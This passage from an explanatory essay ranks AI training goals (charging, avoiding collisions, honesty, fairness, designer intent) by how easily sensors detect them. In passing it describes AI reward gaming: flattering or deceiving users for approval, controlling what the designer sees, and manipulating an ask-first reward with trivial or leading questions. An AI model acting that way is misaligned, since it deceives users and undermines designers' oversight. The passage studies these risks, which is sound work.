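| Keep the battery charged | Sensors for current and charge level | Within seconds | Faulty sensors or tampering |
| Avoid bumping into people | A contact sensor | At once | Near misses leave no signal |
| Write software that works | Automated tests | Within minutes | Tests cover only some uses |
| Win the user's approval | Ratings and thanks | Within minutes | The user can be flattered or deceived |
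| Be honest | Claims that someone can check | Minutes to never | Many claims are uncheckable, and true ones can mislead |
| Treat people fairly | The judgements of those affected | Days to years | People disagree, and those who lose out may not know it |
| Make someone's life better | What the person later says and does | Months to years | Life has many other influences, and pleasure is misleading |
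| Do what the designer intends | The designer's answers and corrections | When the designer notices | The designer may have no intention about the case |

Avoiding people ranks below charging because its detector responds only when the robot hits someone. An engineer needs collisions to train the predictor, and would have to get them from simulations or padded dummies. The predictor might then learn to predict collisions with dummies but not with people.

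Approval ranks above honesty only because it is easier to detect. Few developers would want approval to be an AI's final goal, but an AI trained for honesty or kindness from ratings alone will probably learn to seek it. Honesty has an advantage over fairness because a false claim about a train timetable is false whoever reads it. An engineer can train the predictor on such claims and hope that it generalises to claims nobody can check.

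Sensors can detect a person's immediate reactions well, but the goal of making someone's life better depends on long-term effects. A smile appears within seconds, while it may not be clear for ten years whether giving up medical school was good for a person. By then, an AI would have taken millions of other actions, and a predictor could hardly tell which of them had affected the outcome.

"Do what the designer intends" comes last because a sensor would have to detect an intention that is in someone else's mind and may not exist yet. A designer who has never thought about whether a robot should break a window to reach a fire has no intention about this for a sensor to detect. The designer's reactions are some evidence of intent, but they come after the action and depend on what the AI lets the designer see.

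This goal does have one advantage over salt, because an AI can ask the designer before it acts, whereas the tongue responds only after the brine reaches it. An engineer might therefore reward something easier to detect, such as stopping to ask before an unusual action, since a log would record every question. The AI could still earn the reward by asking trivial questions, or by wording the important ones so that the designer is likely to say yes.
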